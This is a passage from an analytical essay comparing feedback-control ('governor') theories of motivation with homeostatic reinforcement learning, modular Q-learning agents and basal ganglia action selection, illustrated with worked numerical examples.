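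Whether the animal survives can depend on the size of the margin. Suppose food and water are four steps apart. Hunger and thirst each grow by 0.2 a step, whatever the animal is doing. Each step of eating reduces hunger by 1, and each step of drinking reduces thirst by 1. With a margin of 1, the animal switches once the other need is larger by 1. It therefore reaches the food with its hunger 1 above its thirst and leaves when its thirst is 1 above its hunger. Because both needs grow at the same rate, only eating changes the difference between them, so the animal eats 2 units. It then walks four steps to the water, drinks 2 units and walks four steps back.

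Each cycle takes 12 steps, during which each need grows by 2.4 and falls by 2. The animal therefore gets hungrier and thirstier each cycle, and unless something changes it will die even though food and water are only four steps apart. With a margin of 3, it stays long enough to consume 6 units per visit, and both needs shrink.

| | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Units consumed per visit | 2 | 6 |
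| Steps in a full cycle | 12 | 20 |
| Growth of each need per cycle | 2.4 | 4 |
| Fall of each need per cycle | 2 | 6 |
| Share of time spent walking | 67% | 40% |
| Hunger after 60 steps, if it starts at 10 | 12 | 4 |

The animal breaks even at a margin of 4/3. In general, if food and water are L steps apart and each need grows by g per step, the margin must be larger than gL / (1 − 2g). Doubling the distance doubles the required margin. When g reaches 0.5, no margin is enough, because meeting each need would take half of the animal's time, leaving none for walking.

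Too wide a margin is also dangerous. Suppose the animal dies when either need reaches 10. The margin then has to stay below 9.2, because the neglected need is at least as large as the margin when the animal sets out and grows by 0.8 on the way. The animal in the example has plenty of room between 4/3 and 9.2, so evolution would not have to tune the margin very precisely.

Slime Mold Time Mold ask whether the margin is a fixed number of votes or a fraction of them, and whether the question is even meaningful. It is meaningful in this example, because the two kinds of margin lead to different outcomes. If the other need has to be 20% larger before the animal switches, the margin is small while both needs are small, and the animal wastes its time walking back and forth. This makes the needs grow, and the margin grows with them. The needs level off when they are about 6.7 and 8 at the moment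 of switching, where the margin is 4/3. The animal survives but is always fairly hungry and thirsty, whereas with a fixed margin it either gets steadily worse or eats and drinks its fill.

### Needs that inhibit each other

An animal could keep eating until its thirst exceeded its hunger by some margin, even if no part of its brain compared the two. Suppose that one circuit drives eating, another drives drinking, and each inhibits the other. The activity of the drinking circuit equals thirst minus 1.2 times the activity of the eating circuit, and it can't fall below zero. The eating circuit follows the same rule, with hunger in place of thirst and the two circuits swapped. While an animal with a hunger of 6 is eating, the drinking circuit stays inactive until thirst passes 7.2, which is 20% more than hunger. This margin comes entirely from the strength of the inhibition.

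In an early model of this kind, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz pictured each motivation as a reservoir that fills until a valve opens and releases the behaviour. Later models added feedback loops and let the motivations compete. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020) write in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* that the deficits in these models usually inhibit each other directly or bias a switch between behaviours. They add that such models reproduce many observations but are difficult to match to actual neural circuits.

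Their own model replaces the circuits with a ball in a landscape that has two valleys, one for eating and one for drinking. The ball's position x is 0 at eating and 1 at drinking, and the height of the ground is

V(x) = x²(1 − x)² + hunger × x² + thirst × (1 − x)².

Thirst raises the ground on the eating side, so the eating valley gets shallower as thirst grows. With hunger at zero, the formula gives these heights for the hill between the valleys:

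| Thirst | Climb from eating to drinking | Climb from drinking to eating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.105 |

At 0.125 the eating valley disappears and the ball rolls into the drinking valley. The ball can also get there earlier because the model shakes it at random, with a strength that Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues call arousal. The average wait before the ball gets over the hill grows exponentially with the hill's height. In their simulations, a thirstier animal therefore stops eating sooner and drinks for longer before it goes back to eating, and they report that real animals behave similarly. When the two valleys are equally deep, the model produces time-sharing, in which the animal alternates between eating and drinking even though neither need has changed.

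In this model, an animal becomes less persistent as both needs grow. If hunger and thirst are equal, the hill between the valleys has a height of (¼ − need)², which shrinks as the needs rise towards ¼. At ¼ the valleys merge into one, halfway between eating and drinking, and the animal dithers. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a simple vehicle that had to leave a warm area to reach food in the cold. It set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to finish the trip, and for a while its two valleys merged. Animals in conflict do sometimes behave this way. But in the example with food and water four steps apart, persistence matters most when both needs are strong, and mutual inhibition, with its 20% margin, makes the animal more persistent as its needs grow.

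Even this model converts each deficit to a number between 0 and 1, and gives extra weight to extreme values, before hunger and cold can shape the landscape. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues call the result a common currency. So competition between separate loops can still depend on one scale.

### A central switch

Direct inhibition takes a lot of wiring. If each of ten governors inhibits all the others, there are 90 connections, and an eleventh governor adds 20 more. If each instead sends its bid to a central switch and receives an answer, ten governors need only 20 connections, and an eleventh adds two.

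Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, argue that a central switch has significant advantages when several systems compete for a limited resource, such as the muscles or attention. They propose that the vertebrate basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, evolved to be that switch.

The basal ganglia hold actions back by default. Slime Mold Time Mold quote a description of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, from Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. Different regions of the lamprey's brain send bids for actions, such as mating or fleeing, to the striatum, where most signals enter the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia inhibit the regions that would carry out those actions until one bid wins, then lift the inhibition from that action, and the lamprey moves. Prescott, Gurney and Redgrave, in *Basal Ganglia*, describe an influential view of the anatomy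 as parallel loops or channels, which would keep the bids separate until they compete. In computer models of the circuit, a strong bid removes the inhibition from its own channel and increases it on the others, so one bid can clearly win without direct connections between the bidders.

Slime Mold Time Mold say they designed their scheme without any concern for neuroscience, and they take its similarity to the 1999 model as a reason for optimism. The similarity supports their selector, though less than a fully independent discovery would, since cybernetics inspired both. It doesn't support the governors, because a central switch works the same way whether a bid for eating comes from a hunger loop or from a brain that has learned how much eating is worth. Either way, the switch has to compare the bids, and once it sums them, the totals can serve as a utility function.

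### Skipping a drink before a journey

Byrnes's other objection concerns foresight. He sometimes drinks less now so that he won't need a toilet later. But his bladder is empty when he decides this, so its governor has no error to correct, and he asks how that governor could influence the decision. He adds that he may have misunderstood the theory.

The pain governor can vote against touching a hot stove even when its error is zero, meaning the animal isn't in pain. By the same rule, the bladder governor can vote against drinking a glass of water. But touching a hot stove hurts at once, while a full bladder may be two hours away and may not matter even then. The drink is harmless before an evening at home but a mistake before a long bus ride with no toilet. To vote correctly, the governor needs information about the upcoming ride, its length and the lack of a toilet.

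It also has to turn a forecast covering several hours into a vote count. Suppose a passenger has a thirst error of 4, which would stay about the same for four hours unless she drank a glass of water, which would remove it. If she drinks, her bladder error will be 0 after one hour, 2 after two, 5 after three and 8 after four. If votes depend on the change in the next few minutes, thirst has 4 votes and the bladder none, so she drinks. If they depend on the worst moment of the journey, the bladder has 8 votes to thirst's 4, so she doesn't. If they depend on the total over the four hourly readings, thirst has 16 votes to the bladder's 15, so she drinks. Slime Mold Time Mold's phrase "predicted change" is compatible with all three rules, so the theory doesn't yet predict what she will do.

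Adding up the predicted errors seems like the natural choice, and it makes the theory resemble the one it opposes. In learning models, an action's value is the total future reward an agent expects from it. If a smaller error counts as a larger reward, a governor that predicts its total future error is estimating a value. Each governor would then be a separate learner with its own value function.

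Slime Mold Time Mold could explain why someone skips a glass of water before a bus ride by appealing to executive function, which in their scheme handles very long-term planning. But they also say that actions without a governor behind them are hard, and skipping the water usually isn't. Byrnes also objects to executive function, at least as an inner agent that fights urges with willpower. He thinks innate drives and learning can do everything attributed to it. Slime Mold Time Mold nearly agree, since they suggest that self-control may be the combined effect of social emotions such as shame.

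An animal can prepare for a future shortage without predicting it. Simon's organism avoids starving by starting its search while it still has food for H moves. This fixed threshold works because food is always equally hard to find, but no such threshold can deal with the bus ride. If someone tells the passenger that the bus has a toilet after all, she can drink at once, without learning from a few comfortable journeys. She must be using knowledge about buses that isn't tied to any particular need. Byrnes makes a similar point about spelling, which people learn and remember although no governor seems to be in charge of it.

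The simplest way for governors to use such knowledge is to share one model of the world. The model predicts what will happen, and each governor evaluates the prediction by its own error. This is close to Byrnes's view, in which the brain predicts the consequences of a plan and then assigns them a value. The remaining difference is whether the brain learns one value for the whole prediction or a separate one for each need.

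## Can many control errors be turned into one reward?

A simple formula can turn many control errors into one reward, but several formulas can do this, and they predict different behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed a family of them in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Their theory revives Hull's idea that reducing a drive is rewarding, and is meant to fill a gap in each of the older approaches. Feedback models explain when a hungry animal should look for food, but not how it learns where to look. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns from rewards, but takes the rewards as given.

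### Reward as a step towards the set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning treats the body's state and its set point as two points in a space with one axis for each need, like the earlier graph of energy and water. Keramati and Gutkin use the word drive for the distance between the two, so in their theory an animal has a single drive that covers all its needs:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

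Here H is the state of the body, h₁ is the current level of the first need (water, say), and h₁* is its set point. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts. The exponents n and m are free parameters. A larger n gives extra weight to large errors, and a larger m compresses the total.

If an outcome K, such as a meal, moves the body from H to H + K, the reward is the fall in drive:

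r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. (The 2014 paper gives n = m = 1 for this case, which looks like a misprint, since those exponents give the plain sum of the errors.) An animal with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 4 has a drive of 5, as before. One unit of water leaves errors of 3 and 3 and a drive of about 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. One unit of food leaves errors of 2 and 4 and a drive of about 4.47, so the reward is 0.53. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same food would reduce its drive from 3 to 2, for a reward of 1, so thirst almost halves the reward for eating.

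With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared errors, and thirst no longer matters to the reward for food. The food takes the drive from 25 to 20 when the animal is thirsty and from 9 to 4 when it isn't, and earns 5 either way. Other exponents give other results:

| Exponents | Reward for food, thirst 4 | Reward for food, thirst 0 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2, m = 2 | 0.53 | 1 |
| n = 3, m = 2 | 1.05 | 2.37 |
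| n = 2, m = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| n = 2, m = ½ | 225 | 65 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because each formula has its own scale. The exponent m determines how one need affects the reward for satisfying another. When m is above 1, each need makes the others less rewarding to satisfy. When m is 1, they have no effect on each other, and when it is below 1, they make each other more rewarding to satisfy, somewhat like Hull's general drive. If m is 1, each control loop can calculate its reward from its own error, and the brain can add up the results. With any other m, the reward for eating depends on thirst, so a hunger loop that senses only hunger can't calculate it.

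Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. They need n to be larger than m so that the reward from a unit of food grows with hunger. Under straight-line distance, a unit of food gives an animal with only one need a reward of 1 whether its hunger is 3 or 30, although hungrier animals clearly work harder for food.

The formula has no weights for the different needs, but the choice of units has the same effect. Measuring water in smaller units makes every thirst error a larger number, so thirst counts for more.

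### Finding the exponents in behaviour

An experimenter can't find m just by watching an animal choose between food and water. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of squares, so the two formulas rank all certain, immediate outcomes in the same order, as the thermostat's two utility functions do. The experimenter also has to measure how much the animal wants the food.

One way is to make the animal work on a progressive ratio schedule, where each reward requires more lever presses than the last. The number at which the animal gives up, its breakpoint, shows how much the reward is worth to it. If thirst lowers the breakpoint for food, that would suggest m is above 1, but it could also happen because dry food makes an animal thirstier. Suppose the drive is the sum of squares and each unit of food uses up half a unit of water. Food then gives a reward of 4.75 without thirst but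 only 0.75 at a thirst of 4, even though the formula has no interaction between the needs. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using food that contains just enough water to leave thirst unchanged.

Gambles offer a second way to distinguish straight-line distance from the sum of squares. Suppose an animal with a hunger of 3 can have either one unit of food for certain or a coin flip between two units and nothing. Under straight-line distance, an animal without thirst is indifferent, since both options give an average reward of 1. At a thirst of 4, the certain food gives a reward of 0.53 and the coin flip averages 0.44, so thirst makes the animal more cautious about food. Under the sum of squares, the certain food gives 5 and the coin flip averages 4, however thirsty the animal is.

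The evidence that Keramati and Gutkin cite suggests that m is above 1. Calcium deprivation reduces appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), their earlier version of the theory, adds that thirst impairs responses for food and hunger impairs responses for water. These findings show that needs interfere with each other, but they don't determine the exponents, and the thirst result in particular may be partly due to the food being dry.

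### More reward, less deviation

The theory's central result is that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. Suppose the earlier animal, with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 4, can drink its fill in one step and eat its fill in another, and that distance is measured in a straight line. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

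If the animal drinks first, its drive goes from 5 to 3 to 0. The rewards are 2 and then 3, worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If it eats first, the drive goes from 5 to 4 to 0, and the rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Drinking first earns more and leaves the animal closer to its set point between the two actions.

This works for any sequence of steps because each drive along the way counts twice. The 3 in the first plan reduces the first reward by 3, since it is where that step ends. It then adds 0.9 × 3 to the total, since it is where the next step begins. What remains is a loss of 0.1 × 3. Adding up all the steps gives

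total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive,

where D₀ is the drive at the start and the total discounted drive is D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ and so on. For the two plans, this gives 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7 and 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6. The animal can't change D₀, so the only way to increase its reward is to reduce the drives that follow.

The proof requires γ to be below 1 and every path to end at the set point, since otherwise some drive remains. The animal must also predict correctly, on average, what each outcome will do to its body. If γ is 1, both plans earn 5, and so does a plan that takes the drive from 5 to 20 before bringing it to 0. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

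That conclusion depends on rewarding changes in drive. An agent penalized at each step by an amount equal to its current drive would prefer drinking first even without discounting, because its penalties would total 3 instead of 4. So the result explains why an agent rewarded for changes in drive needs to discount, but it can't show that animals discount for this reason. It also doesn't support any particular exponents, because the proof works for any measure of drive that is zero at the set point.

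A plan can also keep the total deviation low and still kill the animal. Suppose an animal dies when its drive reaches 9. A plan with drives of 1, 10, 0 and 0 has a discounted total of 10, while one with drives of 5, 5, 5 and 0 has a total of about 13.6. The first plan is better by the formula, but the animal dies at the second step. A larger n helps because it makes extreme errors count for more, but the theory still sets no absolute limit on drive.

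Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent could learn to avoid extremes without visiting them first. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, and moved one unit towards or away from it at each step. It never got more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. When they ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This result is impressive for agents that began with a random walk, but if the lethal limit had been 45, at least one of them would have died while learning.

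### What the theory explains in animals

The theory's most striking success is explaining why animals act before they have an error to correct. J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same, because warming up at the cue reduces its deviation from normal temperature over the following hours.

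The exponents determine whether such preparation is worthwhile. Suppose a cue signals a cold spell that will lower body temperature by 2 degrees at the next step. An animal that does nothing has deviations of 0 and then 2. One that warms up by 1 degree beforehand has deviations of 1 and then 1. If the drive is straight-line distance and γ is 0.9, the discounted totals are 1.8 for doing nothing and 1.9 for warming up, so the animal should do nothing. If the drive is the squared error, the totals are 3.6 and 1.9, so it should warm up. In this example, the theory predicts preparation only if n is larger than m.

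Another old experiment separates the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. D. McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. The second group never adopted it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

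This is awkward for a theory in which relieving a need is the reward. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what the food or water will do. This estimate determines the reward, although thirst still depends on how much water the body actually receives. Water put directly into the stomach isn't tasted, so it isn't rewarding. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate its calories. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a mistaken estimate could account for almost any mismatch between reward and need. A fair test would have to measure the animal's expectations separately.

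Keramati and Gutkin need an extra assumption to explain overeating. They add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food, and the animal receives this bonus however full it is. If the drive is the squared error, the bonus shifts the level at which eating stops by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nourishment in each portion. With a bonus of 4 and portions of one unit, the animal would settle about 2 units above its set point. Because they add T to produce overeating, the simulation shows how the bonus would work but is not independent evidence that it exists. The bonus also breaks the link between reward and stability, because the reward is no longer just the fall in drive.

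One of their predictions could help distinguish the theory from simple feedback. Suppose an animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food at a time, and the experimenter cuts the portion to an eighth of a gram. In their simulation of classical feedback, an animal that eats whenever it falls below its set point starts pressing at a higher, steady rate. An animal that has learned to expect large portions waits as long as usual, finds the first portion too small, and presses several times in a burst before settling down. But a feedback loop with hysteresis would also produce a burst each time the animal got hungry, while the learning model predicts only one burst. The experiment would need to run long enough to show whether the bursts recur.

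### A body that never stands still

In the 2014 model, the body stays as it is unless something happens to it. An agent that reached its set point could stop acting and remain there forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the body drift continuously as it uses up its resources, so the agent always has something to correct. They proved the same link between reward and deviation in continuous time:

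V = D + ln γ × J

V is the total discounted reward from now on, D is the current drive, and J is the total discounted drive from now on. The natural logarithm ln γ is negative (about −0.105 when γ is 0.9), so a larger J again means less reward. The path no longer has to end at the set point, because discounting makes the distant future negligible when errors are bounded.

They gave their simulated agent the rule for calculating its drive from its errors, but it had to learn how its body worked and where to find resources. It could walk, run, eat and sleep, and it grew tired if it moved for too long. After training, it predicted less future deviation near whichever resource it needed. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) ran a similar agent with two resources and set points of 1 and 2. In runs of up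 to 14,000 steps, it learned to go directly to the resources and keep both levels near their set points. These simulations show that the method works for a few needs in a small, stable world. They include no animal data, and both papers warn that an agent with many internal variables might fail to learn.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review later work on the theory, including robots and simulated bodies that learn to move because they need food. They also discuss bodily variables that depend on each other. During an infection, for example, a fever moves body temperature away from its normal level but helps the immune system recover, so a larger error now can mean less total error later. A control loop that only defended normal temperature would fight the fever. The review also connects the theory to control engineering. If the agent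 knows exactly how its body and surroundings work, it has nothing left to learn, and its task becomes a standard optimal control problem with drive as the quantity to minimize. Gutkin helped create the theory, so the review's enthusiasm deserves some caution, but the mathematics supports this connection to optimal control.

### The mouse with two levers

Slime Mold Time Mold argue that building a mind on reward and value leads to contradictions, and their main example is a mouse in a cage with an unstable temperature. A red lever heats the cage and a blue one cools it. One day the cage is too hot. The mouse tries the red lever, gets hotter, and gives the lever a value of −1. It tries the blue lever, cools down, and gives it +1. The mouse keeps pressing blue until it is too cold. Pressing blue then becomes punishing, and the lever's value falls to 0. Now the mouse is freezing but does nothing,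 because blue is worth 0 and red, which would warm it, is still worth −1.

As with the doughnuts, the contradiction disappears if the value of each lever depends on the mouse's temperature. Suppose each press changes body temperature by one degree. At 2 degrees above the set point, pressing blue reduces the error to 1 and gives a reward of +1, while pressing red raises the error to 3 and gives a reward of −1. At 2 degrees below, the rewards are reversed. The mouse therefore needs four values, two for when it is hot and two for when it is cold.

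In fact, the rewards in the story already depend on temperature, since blue is rewarding in the heat and punishing in the cold. The mouse goes wrong because it stores one value for each lever and forgets the conditions in which it learned that value. Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Slime Mold Time Mold go on to describe, doesn't do this. It stores a value Q(S, A) for each action A in each state S, and after each action it makes the update

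new Q(S, A) = old Q(S, A) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q(S, A)),

where α, the learning rate, determines how much a single experience counts. If S includes body temperature, a Q-learning mouse will press red when it is cold, once it has tried it.

Slime Mold Time Mold anticipate this reply, and their answer is stronger than the original example. A mouse that stores separate values for separate states might need thousands of them, such as for sunny days, overcast days, or times when the lab technicians are talking too loudly. It also wouldn't generalise, because if it had learned only that blue is bad in the cold, it would have no reason to try blue in the heat.

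This is a problem for a table of values. Ten needs with ten levels each give ten billion bodily states, before the table includes anything outside the body. Keramati and Gutkin call learning over all combinations of bodily and external states "rather impossible in practice". They suggest that a learning system could exploit regularities in the task. For example, the mouse's hunger doesn't change where the levers are.

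The mouse can solve its problem more simply by remembering what the levers do. If it knows that the blue lever lowers its temperature by one degree, it can calculate the reward for pressing that lever at any temperature, including one it has never experienced. Slime Mold Time Mold recommend this kind of memory, and they seem right to. But this memory is compatible with value, because the mouse can use it to predict its next bodily state and then work out how good that state would be.

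Slime Mold Time Mold's own alternative may not avoid the problem. They suggest that each governor run an algorithm like Q-learning to track how actions in different states affect its error. When a person stands by a campfire on a freezing day, the governor that prevents overheating has an error of zero before and after, so a record of changes in its error would contain nothing about campfires. On a hot day, it would have to learn about them from scratch. Slime Mold Time Mold notice this difficulty but do not resolve it. A governor that recorded changes in body temperature would avoid it, but it would then be learning how the world works, which a single shared model could do for all the governors.

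Animals seem to use more than one method. Keramati and Gutkin report that habits, much like values in a table, don't adjust to a new bodily state without more learning. Some automatic responses to cues adjust at once, even when the animal has never experienced the outcome in its current state. Deliberate, goal-directed actions adjust only after the animal experiences the outcome again in its new state. For example, a rat that learned to press a lever for a particular food while full might not press harder when hungry until it has eaten that food while hungry.

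### Byrnes's two steps

Byrnes puts learning between the drives and the actions. The drives supply reward, and the brain learns from that reward which thoughts and plans lead to good results, then uses what it has learned to choose between them. A hunger circuit therefore influences the decision to go to the kitchen mostly through the reward it gives for eating, and the circuit itself needs no information about kitchens.

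Byrnes assigns the two jobs to different parts of the brain. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine essay explaining his view, describes a learning subsystem that includes the cortex and striatum. It models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. His steering subsystem lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the innate drives. Byrnes calls the predicted worth of a plan its "valence guess" and the brain's later evaluation of the plan its "actual valence". These correspond roughly to value and reward in learning models.

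In Byrnes's account, the freezing mouse presses the red lever even if it has only ever used that lever in the heat. Its model of the world predicts that the lever will bring warmth, and it has learned from experience that relief from cold is good. The mouse mainly values the expected relief, and it values the lever because pressing it leads to that relief. This answers the complaint about generalisation, because the mouse doesn't need a separate value for every lever in every kind of weather.

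The evidence on goal-directed actions gives Byrnes some support. A newly hungry rat needs to taste a familiar food again before it will work harder for it. It shouldn't need to if a hunger governor voted directly for any food that would reduce its error. The delay makes more sense if the rat relies on a learned value that its new hunger hasn't yet updated. But a governor could also be slow to learn that a particular food reduces hunger, and some automatic responses change at once, which fits direct control by the drives better. Each account may be right about part of the animal's behaviour.

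Byrnes doesn't give a formula for combining the drives into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin's formula could fill that gap for food, water and warmth, but not for everything he has in mind. He regards correcting a bodily error as an important special case of something good happening, and his other examples include a beautiful view and a lick from a beloved puppy. He thinks it is close to a tautology to say that the view corrects a shortage of beautiful views. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory applies only to rewards tied to a regulated variable, and they leave social rewards and novelty for future work. Byrnes's account allows for such rewards, but without a formula it can't predict how much a puppy's affection is worth to someone who is also hungry.

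## Does an agent learn better with one value or with one for each need?

An agent that learns a separate value for each need can do better than one that learns a single value for all of them, at least in small simulated worlds. But combining the separate values can lead to a choice that serves none of the needs, and the usual fix makes the agent behave much like one with a single value.

The simplest agent of this kind, called a modular agent, has a separate Q-learner for each need. After every action, each learner applies the update rule from the freezing mouse example, using its own values and the reward for its own need. The rule moves the old value a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state.

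Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the thirst learner gives walking to the stream a value of 2. The animal walks there, the first sip brings a reward of 1, and the best action at the stream has a value of 4. The new value of the walk is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 3.6 − 2) = 3.3. The hunger learner also updates its value for the walk, even though its reward was zero. The agent adds up the learners' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

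### Four needs on a grid

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with a single learner. The agent lived in a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. It had a separate need for each resource, tracked by an internal level with a set point of 5. It started in the middle of the grid with all four levels at 0.5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, so a level at its set point would take 1,250 steps to reach zero. The agent could move in four directions, and it saw its own four levels and the resources on the nine squares around it. It had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

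Both designs used deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the values instead of storing them in a table. The single agent had one large network and the modular agent had four smaller ones, but each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. All the networks received the same information, but their rewards differed. The single agent's reward was the fall in its total drive, while each module's reward was the fall in the drive from its own need. Dulberg and colleagues measured performance by adding up the four errors at each step and averaging the total over the second half of the agent's life.

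A learning agent usually needs to try some actions at random, or it may never find anything better than its first habit. Dulberg and colleagues started both agents with entirely random moves, then reduced the random share to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single agent did better the longer this period lasted. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best single agents even when the period lasted only one step.

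Their explanation is that exploration driven by one need also helps the agent learn about the others. When thirst takes the agent to the water, the hunger learner also learns what lies on the way. This would ease a difficulty that Yoshida and colleagues describe, in which an agent that has found water has to keep using it while still looking for food.

In another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life, so the agent could no longer change it. The modular agents still kept the other three levels near their set points. The single agents lost control of those three and did not clearly recover.

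This second result may owe more to the reward formula than to the number of learners. The single agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the errors' fourth powers (n = 4 and m = 2 in the earlier notation). A level stuck at 20 has an error of 15, which gives a drive of 225. An error of 2 in another need raises the drive to only about 225.04, so correcting it earns the single agent about 0.04. The same correction would earn 4 if the agent's other needs were satisfied. A module earns 4 in both cases, because its drive is the square of its own error. The single agent therefore lost almost all its incentive to look after the other three needs. A fairer comparison would use a single learner rewarded with the sum of the four modules' rewards, but the 2022 experiments do not include one. The modules do deserve some credit, since their networks also received the abnormal reading of 20 as input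 and still worked.

The follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports simulations in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, coped with changes in their world, and continued to regulate themselves well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representation, meaning that each network has something simpler to learn.

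### Is it the needs or the learning?

Efficient representation would help with any task that splits into parts, whether or not the parts are needs. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that collected five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid. Fruit could appear in ten places, and the agent learned a separate value for each place. A second agent had the same network and the same total reward but learned only the sum of the values. The agent with separate values did clearly better. Both learned from random moves, so exploration can't explain the difference. The agent's only need was fruit, so its separate values didn't correspond to separate needs.

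In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) removed exploration by calculating the correct values for 1,000 arrangements of fruit on a small grid and training networks to reproduce them. If a network could learn its target perfectly, the true total value would lead to better choices than the sum of separately calculated values. With only 1,000 examples, networks trained on the sum did better because it was easier to learn. Networks learned faster still when trained on the separate values instead of their sum.

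Dividing an agent into parts can help even when the parts do not stand for different needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, specialised modules gave simulated agents more accurate beliefs and better performance in a navigation task. According to *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025), which describes groups of learners that all work on the same task, keeping several value functions helps an agent adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents may have gained some of their robustness from being divided at all, rather than from having a module for each need.

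The claim about exploration also has a counterexample. Van Seijen and colleagues built an agent for Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agent had separate values for every pellet, fruit and ghost, and scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. It also had a good deal of built-in knowledge about the game, so the separate values don't account for all of the improvement. Without added exploration, however, it did very badly because it kept repeating the same poor route. Dulberg and colleagues' agents always made at least 1% of their moves at random, and their falling levels kept changing their goals, which may have prevented this kind of repetition.

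Van Seijen and colleagues solved the problem by adding more learners, including one that gave extra value to actions the agent had rarely tried. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* models people similarly, with one learner for money, another for novelty, and a weighted sum of their values. Exploration may therefore need its own drive, as Slime Mold Time Mold suggest by giving curiosity votes.

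None of these experiments repeats the one with four needs. Laurencon and colleagues (2024) describe the modular design but gave their own agent a single learner for both resources. Independent experiments therefore support the general advantage of splitting up a reward, but the evidence that pursuing one need makes an agent explore in ways that help it meet competing needs comes mostly from one group.

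### When every learner plans to be in charge

The update rule for each need uses the best value in the next state, as if that need's learner alone would choose the next action. In a modular agent, all the learners together determine that choice. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that adding up the values of such learners can lead to poor behaviour overall.

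Laroche and colleagues illustrate the problem with a donkey that is both hungry and thirsty. It can eat, drink or stay where it is, and once it has eaten or drunk, the episode is over. Suppose that food and water are each worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The learners arrive at these values:

| Action | Hunger learner | Thirst learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink | 0 | 10 | 10 |
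| Stay | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The hunger learner gives staying a value of 9 because the donkey could eat at the next step, and the thirst learner gives it 9 because the donkey could drink at the next step. The total counts both, even though the donkey can't do both. So the donkey stays, and because the values are the same at the next step, it stays again.

This resembles the story of Buridan's ass, except that the donkey can get stuck even when its two needs are unequal. If food is worth 12 and water 8, staying is still worth 18. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because there is no tie. The donkey is stuck whenever γ is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of the two. That threshold is 0.6 here and 0.5 when the rewards are equal.

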